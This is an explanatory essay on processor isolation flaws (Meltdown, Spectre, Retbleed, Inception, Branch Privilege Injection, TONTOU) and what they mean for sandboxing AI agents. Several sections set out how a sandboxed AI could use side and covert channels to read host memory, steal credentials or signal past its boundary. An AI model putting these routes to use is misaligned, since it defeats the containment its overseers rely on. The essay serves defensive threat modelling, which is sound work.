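# Hardware isolation failures and the containment of capable AI

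## How processors keep programs apart, and what containing an AI requires

A computer that runs several programs at once has to stop them from interfering with one another. The operating system sets the rules, and the processor enforces many of them by checking every access to memory. Cloud companies depend on this protection when they run many customers' programs on one machine, as do AI developers when they let a model write and run its own code. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read data the processor should have protected, and people have kept finding related flaws since.

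In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect by running it in a restricted computing environment, called a sandbox. Containment is one part of AI control, which covers all measures meant to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Sandboxes can fail because of simple configuration mistakes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon engineers checked six sandboxes whose labels should have blocked internet access, and all six could reach the internet because the software responsible for installing the rule had not done so. An operator can find and correct a mistake like that, but a flaw in the processor can be present even when everything is configured properly.

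### The boundaries, and what enforces each

An isolation boundary is meant to stop code on one side from reading or changing data on the other side, or sending signals to it. The oldest boundaries separate processes from each other and from the kernel. A process is a running program and its memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, opens files, sends network traffic and controls which process runs next. Programs request these services through system calls.

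Hardware enforces both of these boundaries. The processor runs ordinary programs at a privilege level where it blocks any instruction that would reconfigure the machine. It also has a memory management unit, which translates each address a program uses into a physical location, using tables that only the kernel can edit. If a process's table has no entry for some piece of memory, or marks it as reserved for the kernel, the processor blocks the access. This protection depends on the kernel filling in the tables correctly, so a kernel bug can still break the boundary.

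A container adds no hardware protection. It is a group of processes to which the kernel gives separate files, a separate process list and separate network connections, usually with a filter on system calls. Every container on the machine still calls the same kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a filter strict enough to hide most of the kernel breaks a good deal of software. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents on shared clusters, a single kernel vulnerability is enough for escape. Google's gVisor reduces the real kernel's exposure by putting a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between it and the container.

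A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The physical machine is the host, the virtual machine is a guest, and the hypervisor is the software that keeps guests apart from each other and from the host. Processors have virtualization support that gives each guest its own virtual hardware and memory tables, so code that takes over the guest's kernel still hasn't reached the host's. The rest of the isolation depends on the hypervisor and its helper programs. QEMU, a widely used program for emulating a guest's devices, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker, which Agache and colleagues wrote to replace it in Amazon's cloud, has about 50,000. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with only a handful of emulated devices. Each microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, so it is practical to give every job its own.

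These boundaries partly depend on one another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* sorts processor flaws by whether they let a program attack the kernel or another program, or let a guest attack its host or another guest. A further category covers programs that run at the same time on one processor core and share its internals. Linux applies its fixes for eight of the 18 listed flaws at all four boundaries. The Linux kernel also keeps a map of all physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel can potentially read every other program, and a guest that can read its host may be able to read the other guests.

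### What a processor promises, and how it works inside

The maker of a processor publishes an instruction set, called the architecture, which fixes the result each instruction must produce. The way the chip produces those results is called the microarchitecture, and it is meant to be hidden from programs.

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) formally defines the difference between an architecture and the chip that implements it. Let A be the set of states a program can see, meaning the contents of memory and of the processor's registers. The architecture is a function from A to A, and each step is one instruction. The real chip also has a set M of hidden states, so it is a function from A × M to A × M, and each step is one clock tick. For a simple processor that finishes one instruction at a time, the chip is correct if the visible part of its state matches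 the architecture whenever an instruction finishes and does not change in between. This definition does not limit how many ticks an instruction takes or what that number may depend on. Reineke's toy example is a processor that takes 32 ticks for a division, or one tick if the divisor is 0 or 1. Its results are always correct, but anyone who can time the division precisely enough can tell whether the divisor is one of those two values.

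Processors keep this hidden state to run faster. A cache is a small, fast store of recently used data. Reading from it takes a few clock cycles, compared with hundreds for main memory. Programs also reach branches where the next instruction depends on a value that has not arrived yet. The branch predictor guesses from past behaviour which way the program will go, and the chip runs the instructions on that path without waiting, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the chip discards the results.

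A pharmacy can illustrate how this works. The clerk keeps whatever he fetched last on the counter and everything else in the basement. A man walks in, and the clerk mistakes him for a regular. To save time, the clerk opens a confidential file, reads the name of a medicine and brings up the box before checking whether the man may collect it. The check fails and the clerk turns him away. Under the pharmacy's rules nothing has happened, but the box is still on the counter. The man then asks to see several medicines in turn. He can tell which one is in the file because the clerk produces it at once, without going to the basement.

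The counter is the cache, and fetching the box early is speculative execution. In Reineke's terms, discarding the results restores everything in A but leaves M changed. The clerk's habit of guessing is the branch predictor, and a stranger can change what the clerk assumes about the next customer by visiting in a certain pattern for a week. Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* attributes Spectre, which went undetected for years, to a processor security check that comes too late.

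The same program can be safe on one chip and leak on another, and processor makers do not publish enough about their designs for a programmer to tell which. Reineke adds that a future chip could make a program unsafe that is safe today, without violating the instruction set.

### Why correct software is not enough

The clearest example is seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof also covers integrity (programs cannot change anything they have no right to change) and confidentiality (secrets do not leak). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that these results depend on the hardware working as the formal model predicts. Confidentiality alone also depends on the model including every channel through which information can flow, and the developers comment, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but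 its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

It would be hard to do better in software, because the instruction set specifies nothing about timing that a proof could use. *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (Heiser, Murray and Klein, 2020) describes it as a contract for functional correctness that deliberately hides timing. *Time Protection* (2018) had already treated separating programs in memory as a solved problem, but not separating them in time. An operating system could in principle divide the processor's hidden state between programs, or clear it whenever it switches from one to the next. But Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors in earlier tests had no instruction for clearing some of that state, which left channels that no operating system could close.

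Linux has no such proof, and it makes the same assumption. In May 2026, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) submitted a patch that referred to a new written threat model for the kernel, because automated bug-finding tools had brought in a wave of security reports that were mostly about ordinary bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* lists the kernel's guarantees, including that one unprivileged user can keep files, memory and messages private from another. It also lists the kernel's assumptions, such as "the transparency of the branch prediction unit and the cache units". When the hardware does not meet these assumptions, the developers usually add a best-effort fix, which they explicitly do not guarantee.

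Researchers can measure how far real chips fall short of isolating programs. For *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for leaks between virtual machines, kernels and processes. They ran it on six x86-64 processors, found four new leaks and confirmed numerous known ones. They say processor makers build isolation features for the architecture but typically overlook the microarchitecture, so software developers have to patch each leak as it is discovered. Even a careful audit of a sandbox's code can miss these leaks.

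### Reading, changing and signalling

The problem is much older than modern processors. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who lets somebody else's program work on private data. He thought people already knew how to stop that program from reading or modifying anything else. Stopping it from passing on the data it had legitimately received was harder, and he named this the confinement problem. The escape routes he listed include hiding information in the bill for the service and, last, varying how heavily the program loads the machine so that another program can read a message from the changes in speed. Such a channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

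Hardware can fail in each of the ways that worried Lampson's customer.

**Reading** means obtaining data from the other side of the boundary. Attackers usually do this through a side channel, an unintended effect, such as timing, that reveals data its owner meant to protect. The owner has made no mistake and normally doesn't notice the attack. Researchers grade these attacks partly by leak rate, the number of bytes read per second.

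**Changing** means altering data on the other side. The best-known hardware case is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. This works because the memory no longer holds what the kernel wrote there, and timing has little to do with it. The seL4 integrity proof depends on the assumption that memory works correctly, though it needs no assumption about hidden channels.

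**Signalling** means that a cooperating sender and receiver pass messages across the boundary without permission, using a covert channel. Sison describes such a channel between two processes with entirely separate memory. The sender accesses only its own data, but this pushes the receiver's data out of a shared cache, and the receiver detects that its own code runs more slowly. The memory management unit doesn't block this because every access is permitted.

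Heiser and colleagues complain that security researchers have concentrated on accidental leaks from innocent code and neglected deliberate ones. Deliberate signalling is harder to prevent because the sender can repeat the signal and pick the clearest channel available. A boundary that stops a deliberate sender also stops accidental leaks by the same route, but one that stops accidental leaks may not stop a deliberate sender. Most cloud customers can accept the weaker protection because their programs aren't designed to leak data. Someone trying to contain an AI that might be working against them has less reason to accept it.

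### What an agent in a sandbox has to work with

An AI agent is a model that acts by issuing commands and reading the results. The model usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a layout in which the controlling program is also outside and sends in the commands the model requests. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the sandboxes on a separate network from the trusted servers that run training. This separation limits what a processor flaw can expose, because this kind of flaw leaks data from the same machine, and the model's weights are normally on a different one.

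Inside the sandbox, though, the agent can write and run its own code, which attacks on processors generally require. Developers isolate that code from the rest of the machine to different degrees. At Amazon it runs with full administrator rights inside containers that share the machine's kernel, and Yan and colleagues say they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with gVisor alone and later moving some tasks to Kata Containers, which put containers inside lightweight virtual machines. The move was for compatibility with Linux software, but it also strengthened the isolation. DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones. AISI offers full virtual machines for its high-risk tests.

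Agents also get many attempts. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. One unit of DeepSeek's service handles about 3 million a day, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports demand for millions of simultaneous sandboxes during a later training effort. Reflection's model went through more than 100 million training episodes in four weeks. Nearly all of this activity is a model doing its assigned task rather than attacking, but the volume matters because microarchitectural signals are noisy and repetition averages out the noise. The Linux threat model excludes attacks that need billions of trials, on the grounds that ordinary monitoring would detect them long before they worked. That is plausible for agents too if someone monitors processor use. In sampled training runs at Amazon, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 percent of their time waiting for the model's next command, and hours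 of steady measurement should look quite different.

What else is on the machine also matters. A single DeepSeek server holds up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers, many of them potentially running other agents. Each host on Amazon's Lambda service runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs alongside monitoring and logging processes. Some hosts also hold credentials. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents in microVMs, the guest gets only a placeholder for each password or key, and the host swaps in the real one as requests go out. This is a sensible defense against ordinary theft, since an agent that searches its own microVM finds no credentials it can use. But the real key is in the host's memory, and an agent that could read it there might be able to use it anywhere the key works. A failure that only allows reading could therefore let the agent change things too, by using the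 key.

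## Meltdown and Spectre: programs reading memory they were barred from

Processor designers knew that their chips ran some instructions and then discarded the results, but before January 2018 hardly anyone thought this was dangerous. After a wrong guess the chip restored its registers to their earlier state, so the mistake seemed only to waste time. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues write in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that people had assumed these errors had no security implications.

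By the same reasoning, a late permission check did no harm. A chip might fetch kernel memory for an ordinary program before it finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. When the check failed, the chip threw the data away, so the program never received it.

Operating systems relied on this when they listed the kernel's memory in every program's memory tables and marked it off limits. They did so because switching tables at every system call would have been slow. According to *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), hardware makers recommended protecting the kernel this way. *Meltdown: Reading Kernel Memory from User Space*, a later article by the same group, traces the off-limits marking to VAX/VMS, an operating system from the 1970s.

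### Meltdown: a check that came too late

Processors save time through out-of-order execution, which means starting later instructions while an earlier one is still waiting. On the chips that Lipp and colleagues attacked, an instruction that read kernel memory could pass the data to the next instructions before the processor acted on the failed permission check. The processor then cancelled all of these instructions, but the data had already left a trace in the cache, and the program could recover it by timing its memory accesses. The attack didn't need a software bug, and the researchers assumed that the operating system had none.

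The researchers demonstrated Meltdown on seven ordinary Intel PCs and two kinds of Intel cloud server, rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. It worked on Linux kernels from version 2.6.32 to 4.13 and on an up-to-date copy of Windows 10. The attack could also read other programs' memory through the kernel's map of physical memory, which is complete on Linux and macOS and covers most of the memory on Windows. In one test, the team recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

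To measure the leak rate, the team read 12 megabytes of kernel memory whose contents they already knew. The fastest version of the attack averaged 503 kilobytes per second and got 0.02 percent of the bytes wrong. A version that worked on more chips averaged 123 kilobytes per second.

Those rates apply only under good conditions. The later *Meltdown* article reports rates of up to 552 kibibytes (about 565,000 bytes) per second when the data was already in the cache closest to the attacker's processor core. The rate fell to about 12 kibibytes a second when the data was in a more distant cache, and to under 10 bytes a second on most systems when it was only in main memory. Further work raised the main-memory rate to 3.2 kibibytes a second. Copying 16 gigabytes of memory would take about nine hours at 503 kilobytes a second, but about eight weeks at 3.2 kibibytes a second.

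An attacker rarely needs to read all of a machine's memory. An encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, which takes a few seconds to read even at 10 bytes per second if the attacker knows where it is. The group stole a key this way from VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program. They used the kernel's records to find VeraCrypt's memory, so they had to read only a small part of the machine's memory to get the key.

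Lipp and colleagues could not get the attack to work on AMD or Arm processors. They cautioned that these chips might still be vulnerable, because they also ran instructions that came after a forbidden memory access, and the researchers' code might have been too slow to exploit this. The group later succeeded on a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone, whose processor has some cores designed by Arm and some designed by Samsung for the same instruction set. The attack worked only on the Samsung cores.

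### Spectre: a victim that leaks its own data

In Meltdown the attacker's own program reads the forbidden memory. In Spectre the attacker gets another program, the victim, to read it.

Suppose a program holds a list and lets outsiders request items by number. It first checks that the number is within the list's range. Nearly all requests are valid, so the branch predictor starts predicting that the check will pass. If an attacker then sends a number that is too large, the processor may run ahead as if the number were valid and read whatever is stored beyond the end of the list, which could be one of the program's secrets. The processor soon discards the work, but the trace in the cache remains.

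A second form of the attack exploits jumps whose destination the processor doesn't know yet. The attacker influences the branch predictor so that the victim briefly runs some of its own code that it had no reason to run then. This can work between separate programs because they often share a predictor. In *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre*, Horn and Gruss (2018) note that the predictor's entries often carry no label showing which side of a security boundary they came from.

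In both forms, the victim has permission to read everything it reads, so the secret leaks even though the processor applies its memory permissions correctly.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on several Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips that use the Arm instruction set. It therefore affected many more chips than Meltdown did. Their unoptimized demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 tablet, but its attacking code called the victim code directly. In a more realistic Windows test, one program read the memory of another running separately. They had written the victim program themselves but added nothing to help the attack.

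Spectre is harder to use than Meltdown because the attacker has to tailor it to the victim program. The attacker must find a suitable piece of code in that program and get the processor to run it at the right moment. For the Windows test, the researchers found such a piece in a standard system library. Large programs contain a lot of code to search, so this requirement slows an attacker more than it protects the victim.

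### Which boundaries failed

Meltdown broke the boundary between a program and the kernel. This also broke the separation between containers, because they share one kernel. Lipp and colleagues tested three container systems, including Docker, and found that the attack worked in all of them without restrictions. A program in one container could read the memory of the kernel and of every other container on the machine. They confirmed this at a hosting provider by reading memory from a second container that they also controlled.

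Virtual machines were better protected against Meltdown if they were fully virtualized, meaning that each had its own hardware-supported memory tables. Meltdown could expose the hypervisor's memory under an older method called paravirtualization, in which the guest's kernel cooperates with the hypervisor. Lipp and colleagues list full virtualization as one remedy for hosting companies that relied on containers, although they expected it to be expensive.

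Spectre also broke the boundary between a web page and the browser. Browsers run code from any site the user visits, in a sandbox that should keep it away from the rest of the browser's memory. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that read private data from the Google Chrome process it ran in. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, but the researchers used another browser feature to build a clock precise enough for the attack.

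Horn (2018), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, used Spectre to read Linux kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second on an Intel server processor. He had not found any code already in the kernel that he could exploit this way, so he supplied his own through eBPF, a Linux feature that let ordinary users give the kernel small programs to run. On an AMD processor, the attack worked only if an administrator had changed a default setting.

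Horn also read a host's memory from inside a guest virtual machine, at about 1,500 bytes per second. He had administrator rights inside the guest, as people who rent a virtual machine normally do. This was the most worrying result for cloud companies, but the host ran one specific version of the Linux kernel, which was out of date by the time he published, and the attack needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Copying all that memory would have taken well over a year. An attacker looking for a particular password or key would have needed far less time, and Horn thought he could make the attack faster.

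Neither attack could change memory directly, though both could reveal passwords and keys.

### What the first fixes covered

The first fix for Meltdown existed before the attack was public. In May 2017, Gruss and his colleagues published a kernel change called KAISER to solve a different problem. Kernels load at a random location so that an attacker who finds a kernel bug will not know which addresses to target, but researchers had found side channels that revealed the location. KAISER closed those channels by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the tables the processor uses while an ordinary program is running.

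This also stopped Meltdown. If the tables have no entry for the kernel's memory, the processor has no physical address to fetch from, so a late permission check no longer exposes that memory. Linux developers adopted the change as kernel page-table isolation, or KPTI. Microsoft and Apple built similar protections into Windows and macOS while the flaws were still under embargo. With the change, the processor has to switch tables whenever a program calls the kernel, which causes a delay that the old arrangement avoided.

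KPTI leaves a small gap because Intel and AMD processors need a few pieces of kernel memory to stay in every program's page tables, where Meltdown can still read them. According to Lipp and colleagues, these pieces hold no passwords or keys but may hold addresses that reveal the kernel's location. With KPTI installed, their attack no longer recovered any kernel memory.

Fully repairing Meltdown required new hardware, and Intel included a fix in its ninth generation of Core processors. Such a clean fix was possible because the attack violated a rule the processor already had. The designers only had to make the chip enforce that rule before any other instruction could use the data.

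Even so, the repair covered only the path that Meltdown used. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary program could recover data the kernel had recently written by exploiting the store buffer, a part of the chip that holds data on its way to memory. Nobody had explored the store buffer as a source of leaks before. Designers have to find and protect every such path separately, so the clean fix for the original attack does not cover the wider family.

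Spectre had no comparable repair. The victim program is allowed to read its own memory, so the processor has no forbidden access to block, and KPTI makes no difference. The processor also cannot distinguish a harmful guess from a useful one when making it, and it would lose much of its speed if it stopped guessing altogether. Kocher and colleagues thought makeshift fixes could help on particular processors. They argued that a sound solution would need new processor designs, and new instruction sets that specify what a chip may leak, so that hardware and software developers could work from the same rules.

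In the meantime, software developers had to do much of the work. Some changed their compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler can insert a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows whether a check has passed. A program must be recompiled to get this protection, which covers only the places where the compiler or a programmer has recognized the danger. Putting barriers everywhere would be safer but would lose most of the speed gained by guessing. Other compiler changes kept risky jumps away from the branch predictor, and these were the first of many fixes for the second form of Spectre.

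Browser makers first tried to make timing harder by reducing the precision of their clocks and temporarily disabling the feature that let a page build its own clock. This was a weak defense because a less precise clock mainly forces the attacker to take more measurements. Google then made a more lasting change to Chrome by running different websites in separate processes. A malicious page may still be able to read its own process, but that process contains much less worth stealing. KPTI similarly leaves the processor's errors in place but moves secret data out of their reach.

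That approach works only while attackers can't reach from one process into another, and researchers are still finding ways to do so. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a September 2026 attack of the second form on web browsers' compilers. The attack came more than eight years after the first fixes.

### Why nobody noticed for so long

Lipp and colleagues traced Meltdown to Intel processors from 2010, though much older designs were probably affected too. The online encyclopedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* cites reports from January 2018 that Meltdown and Spectre affected nearly all Intel processors made since 1995.

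Intel had publicly documented this behavior. Horn quotes Intel manuals stating that the processor could load data before it knew which way an earlier branch would go. One manual added that the cache could end up holding data that the program had never accessed in normal execution. Intel presented these as facts about performance. To see a security problem, a reader had to combine them with research on cache timing and ask whether the discarded work could have involved someone else's secrets.

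The chips also met the usual standard of correctness, which covers the results of a computation but not its timing, so testing the results would not have revealed Meltdown.

People had known about timing leaks for more than 20 years but had come to treat them as the software writer's responsibility. Earlier cache attacks mostly showed which blocks of memory, each about 64 bytes, a victim had used. This could reveal an encryption key if the program's memory accesses depended on the key, so cryptographers learned to write programs whose accesses did not. Lipp and colleagues say industry and researchers accepted the remaining leakage as a "necessary evil" for efficient computing. Meltdown read the contents of memory directly, and careful programming could not prevent it.

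Outsiders who did want to investigate had little information about how the processors worked. Horn had to infer the design of Intel's branch predictor from experiments, and he warned readers that his explanations of the processor's internals included a lot of speculation.

Researchers had already shown that one program's branches could affect predictions for another, and had used this to learn where the other program's code was located. In that work, information flowed from the victim to the attacker. Horn's idea was to reverse the direction and use the attacker's branches to change what the victim did.

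Anders Fogh, another security researcher, came closer still to Meltdown. He suspected that an ordinary program could use speculative execution to read kernel memory, tried it, and published a negative result in 2017. Lipp and colleagues say that discussions with him in 2016 ultimately led to their discovery. His hypothesis was right, but the attack depends on winning a race inside the processor, so one skilled person's failure to make it work was poor evidence that the processor was safe.

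Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Members of the Lipp group found Meltdown at nearly the same time, independently of him and, in some cases, of one another.

### The same flaws on new chips

Spectre also affects some processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use to design a processor. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, tested all the commercially available RISC-V processors that use out-of-order execution, and found all of them vulnerable. These were SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. Many people had considered the RISC-V chips on the market too simple to be vulnerable, and nobody had demonstrated a complete attack on one.

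SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that the chips are vulnerable to all four major variants of Spectre. Two are the original forms, a third exploits the processor's predictions of where a program will resume after a function ends, and the fourth exploits its guesses that a read from memory does not depend on an earlier write. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. That is about a sixth of the rate Horn achieved against the kernel on an Intel chip in 2018, but fast enough to read a 32-byte key in a tenth of a second.

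The lack of defenses is more surprising than the hardware flaws. By 2026 software developers had been defending against Spectre for eight years, mostly on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The RISC-V study found that compilers, operating systems and applications still had few protections for RISC-V chips. The instruction set had no dedicated barrier to stop speculation, so the researchers had to test which existing instructions stopped it. They also searched the Linux kernel for vulnerable code and wrote patches, several of which the kernel's developers accepted.

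Copying the old defenses to RISC-V chips would not be enough, because the chips differ a lot from one another and, as SC Media notes, lack interfaces through which software could find out how a particular chip behaves. *ProcReverser* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to work out the internal design of processors, cites the study as a reason to test defenses on each processor separately, since both the attacks and the fixes depend on how the manufacturer built it.

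Simpler chips are not necessarily safe either. The summary of the FOSDEM conference talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?* describes powerful side channels even in RISC-V designs that run instructions strictly in order.

Besides RISC-V, another newer design had such problems that month. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) describes a flaw in processors from the Chinese company Loongson, which use their own instruction set. The flaw let ordinary programs read disk-encryption keys and password hashes belonging to other programs and the operating system, even from inside containers and virtual machines. No software patch can fix it, so owners have to replace the processor or turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core at the same time. Loongson has corrected the flaw in its 3A6000 model.

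## Eight years of fixes to branch prediction

Intel, AMD and the Linux developers have been working to fix Spectre variant 2 since January 2018. In this attack, a program plants false predictions in the branch predictor, which makes the kernel briefly run code at an address the attacker has chosen. A fix has to remove the false predictions or stop the kernel from acting on them. Researchers have found ways past most of the fixes.

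The predictor has several parts, and an attacker can plant false information in any of them. The branch target buffer stores the destinations of earlier jumps in a table. When one function (a reusable piece of a program) calls another, the processor records on the return stack where the first should resume. It uses the latest record to predict where the program will go when the called function ends. The branch history is a compact record of the branches the program has just taken. The processor uses it to predict the destination of a jump that has led to different places.

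### Retpoline and Retbleed

The best-known early fix was retpoline, a compiler change for indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. Retpoline replaces each indirect jump with a return instruction and puts a harmless address on the return stack just before it, so that the processor still predicts a destination but predicts the harmless address.

*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) traces how the later fixes grew out of retpoline. AMD at first recommended a simpler fix for its own chips, a barrier before every indirect jump. After researchers showed that the barrier was not enough, AMD adopted retpoline too.

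Retpoline relied on processors predicting returns only from the return stack. In 2022 the Retbleed attack showed that some Intel and AMD processors don't do this. Oracle explains that some Intel processors fall back on the predictor for ordinary jumps when the return stack is empty. Some AMD processors can wrongly predict that any instruction, including a return, is an indirect jump. In both cases, the kernel's returns could use the predictions that retpoline was supposed to avoid.

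The two companies' chips therefore needed different fixes. On Intel processors, the kernel began tracking how deeply function calls were nested so it could refill the return stack when the stack ran out. On AMD processors, the kernel began sending every return through one shared return instruction, and it cleaned the predictor's entry for that instruction each time a program entered the kernel.

### Inception and Safe RET

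AMD's repair relied on the predictor staying clean from when the kernel cleaned it on entry until the next return. But researchers then found that a processor can predict a branch at an address that holds no branch, an effect they called Phantom. The processor detects the mistake almost at once, usually too soon for an attacker to read arbitrary memory.

Inception, published in 2023, used these brief mistakes to make the processor put false entries on the return stack while the kernel was running, after the cleaning had finished. The kernel's next return then went to an address the attacker had chosen.

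AMD replaced the shared return with Safe RET, which has the kernel make one extra function call immediately before every return. The call leaves a harmless address on top of the return stack, so it no longer matters what an attacker put there earlier.

AMD believed Inception could only be exploited by an attacker who could already run code on the machine. Its reason, repeated in a security notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, was that the attacker must know the layout of memory and control enough of the processor's registers. The need to run code locally limits the risk for many computers, but code in a sandbox already runs locally.

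### Separation in hardware: eIBRS and Branch History Injection

Intel meanwhile built a fix, Enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (eIBRS), into its newer processors. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, dates it to late 2018. eIBRS restricts each prediction to the privilege level that created it, so an ordinary program's predictions should have no effect in the kernel. The kernel doesn't have to trigger this protection. AMD later added a similar feature.

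Branch History Injection, which researchers at VU Amsterdam published in 2022, showed that eIBRS kept the program's destinations separate from the kernel's but let the program's branch history carry over into the kernel. An attacker could no longer plant a destination, but it could shape the history to make the kernel pick the wrong one of the kernel's own destinations.

To leak data, the attacker also needs a suitable piece of code at the place where the kernel wrongly jumps. According to Intel's guidance, the Amsterdam researchers had supplied that code themselves through eBPF, the feature for loading small programs into the kernel. Closing eBPF to ordinary users therefore seemed to remove the danger, until later work, InSpectre Gadget, found usable code already in the kernel and made the attack work without eBPF.

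For older processors, Intel then recommended that the kernel run a short software routine on entry to clear the branch history. For newer ones, it recommended a hardware setting that keeps the kernel's history separate from that of ordinary programs.

Both measures were based on the assumption that false history had to come from outside the kernel. In May 2025 an attack named Training Solo showed that branches within the kernel could cause one another to be mispredicted, so separating the kernel from other programs did not help. Several of its variants used classic BPF (cBPF), a simpler predecessor of eBPF that programs use to install filters in the kernel. Intel now also recommends clearing the history after such filters run, and has added an instruction that acts as a barrier between earlier and later history.

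### Branch Privilege Injection and a flush that left things behind

A day after Training Solo, Sandro Rüegge, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich showed that eIBRS itself was broken, whereas Branch History Injection had only worked around it. *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) describes a race inside the processor. Intel's chips update the branch predictor after they run a branch. If the privilege level changes in between, a prediction made by an ordinary program can receive the kernel's label, and eIBRS then treats it as the kernel's own.

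The group found this kind of race in all recent Intel processors. One variant crossed from a program into the kernel, another from a guest into the hypervisor, and a third bypassed the command meant to flush the predictor. The attack read kernel memory on six generations of Intel chips running up-to-date Linux. It reached 5.6 kibibytes per second on Raptor Cove, one of Intel's core designs, nearly three times the rate Horn reported for his kernel attack in 2018. Grunwald describes a live demonstration in which an ordinary user read the contents of the password file on a Linux system with all its protections on.

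Grunwald also reports that the researchers traced the flaw back to the introduction of eIBRS. Nobody had publicly broken Intel's defenses for nearly six years, but the flaw was there throughout. The researchers' view, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the defenses had worked for that time is therefore too strong.

Intel released new microcode, and the ETH group confirmed that it stopped the techniques they had used to detect the flaw. According to the group's measurements, which coercitiv quotes in the forum thread *Massive security hole in CPU's incoming?*, the microcode slowed an Alder Lake processor by up to 2.7 percent. The slowdown from software alternatives ranged from 1.6 percent on Coffee Lake Refresh to 8.3 percent on Rocket Lake. AMD's *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) states that AMD processors do not have the flaw.

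The flush command, called the Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier, had already failed once for a simpler reason. It should discard every prediction for indirect jumps and returns, but *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) reports that a microcode bug let some return predictions survive it on two Intel core designs. Wikner used the surviving predictions to attack one process from another. An operating system that issued the flush whenever it should was still exposed, and reviewing its code would not have revealed the problem.

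Even a working flush of the branch predictor protects only the boundaries where software uses it. The VMScape attack, summarized in Semiconductor Engineering (2025), let a guest virtual machine influence branch predictions in a program on its host.

### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of these fixes have the same structure. Some clean or isolate the predictor when a program enters the kernel, and others, such as Safe RET, clean it just before each protected branch. All of them leave a gap, however short, between the cleaning and the processor's use of the prediction. The fixes depend on nothing hostile affecting the predictor during that gap. The researchers named attacks on this gap TONTOU, for "Time-of-Neutralization to Time-of-Use".

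Trujillo and Yan showed that a well-timed interrupt in the gap could contaminate the predictor again after the cleaning, a technique they call interrupt injection. A computer constantly interrupts its work to handle timers, network traffic and other events, and it can do so at nearly any point in the kernel. Linux lets any user set a timer to the nanosecond. The gap had seemed easy to control because only the kernel's own code runs there. Developers had regarded interrupts as harmless because the code that handles them is also part of the kernel and would at most add noise.

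They tested it on four generations of processors, two from AMD and two from Intel, with all of Linux's default protections on. Each figure below is an average over 100 runs of 100,000 attempts.

| Processor | Fix under test | Share of attempts that caused a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Clearing the history in software | 0.037% |
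| Intel Arrow Lake | Separating the history in hardware | 0.22% |

These percentages are small, but even the lowest amounts to 37 wrong predictions per run, and a program can make attempts very quickly. To check that the interrupts were responsible, the team changed the experiment so that the telltale memory access would fail only if an interrupt had occurred, and the wrong predictions disappeared.

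The AMD results are stronger than the Intel results because the researchers lengthened the gap artificially in the Intel tests but left it at its natural size of two instructions in the AMD tests. Gordon (2026), in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, notes that a processor typically runs those two instructions within tens of nanoseconds. All four tests used a kernel module that the researchers had written.

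The zero for Zen 4 comes from a difference in the chip, not a better version of Safe RET. The researchers used Inception to contaminate the return stack, but on Zen 4 it normally leaves the top entry untouched. Later research found conditions in which Inception can corrupt the whole stack there too, so Trujillo and Yan think an attack on Zen 4 may be possible.

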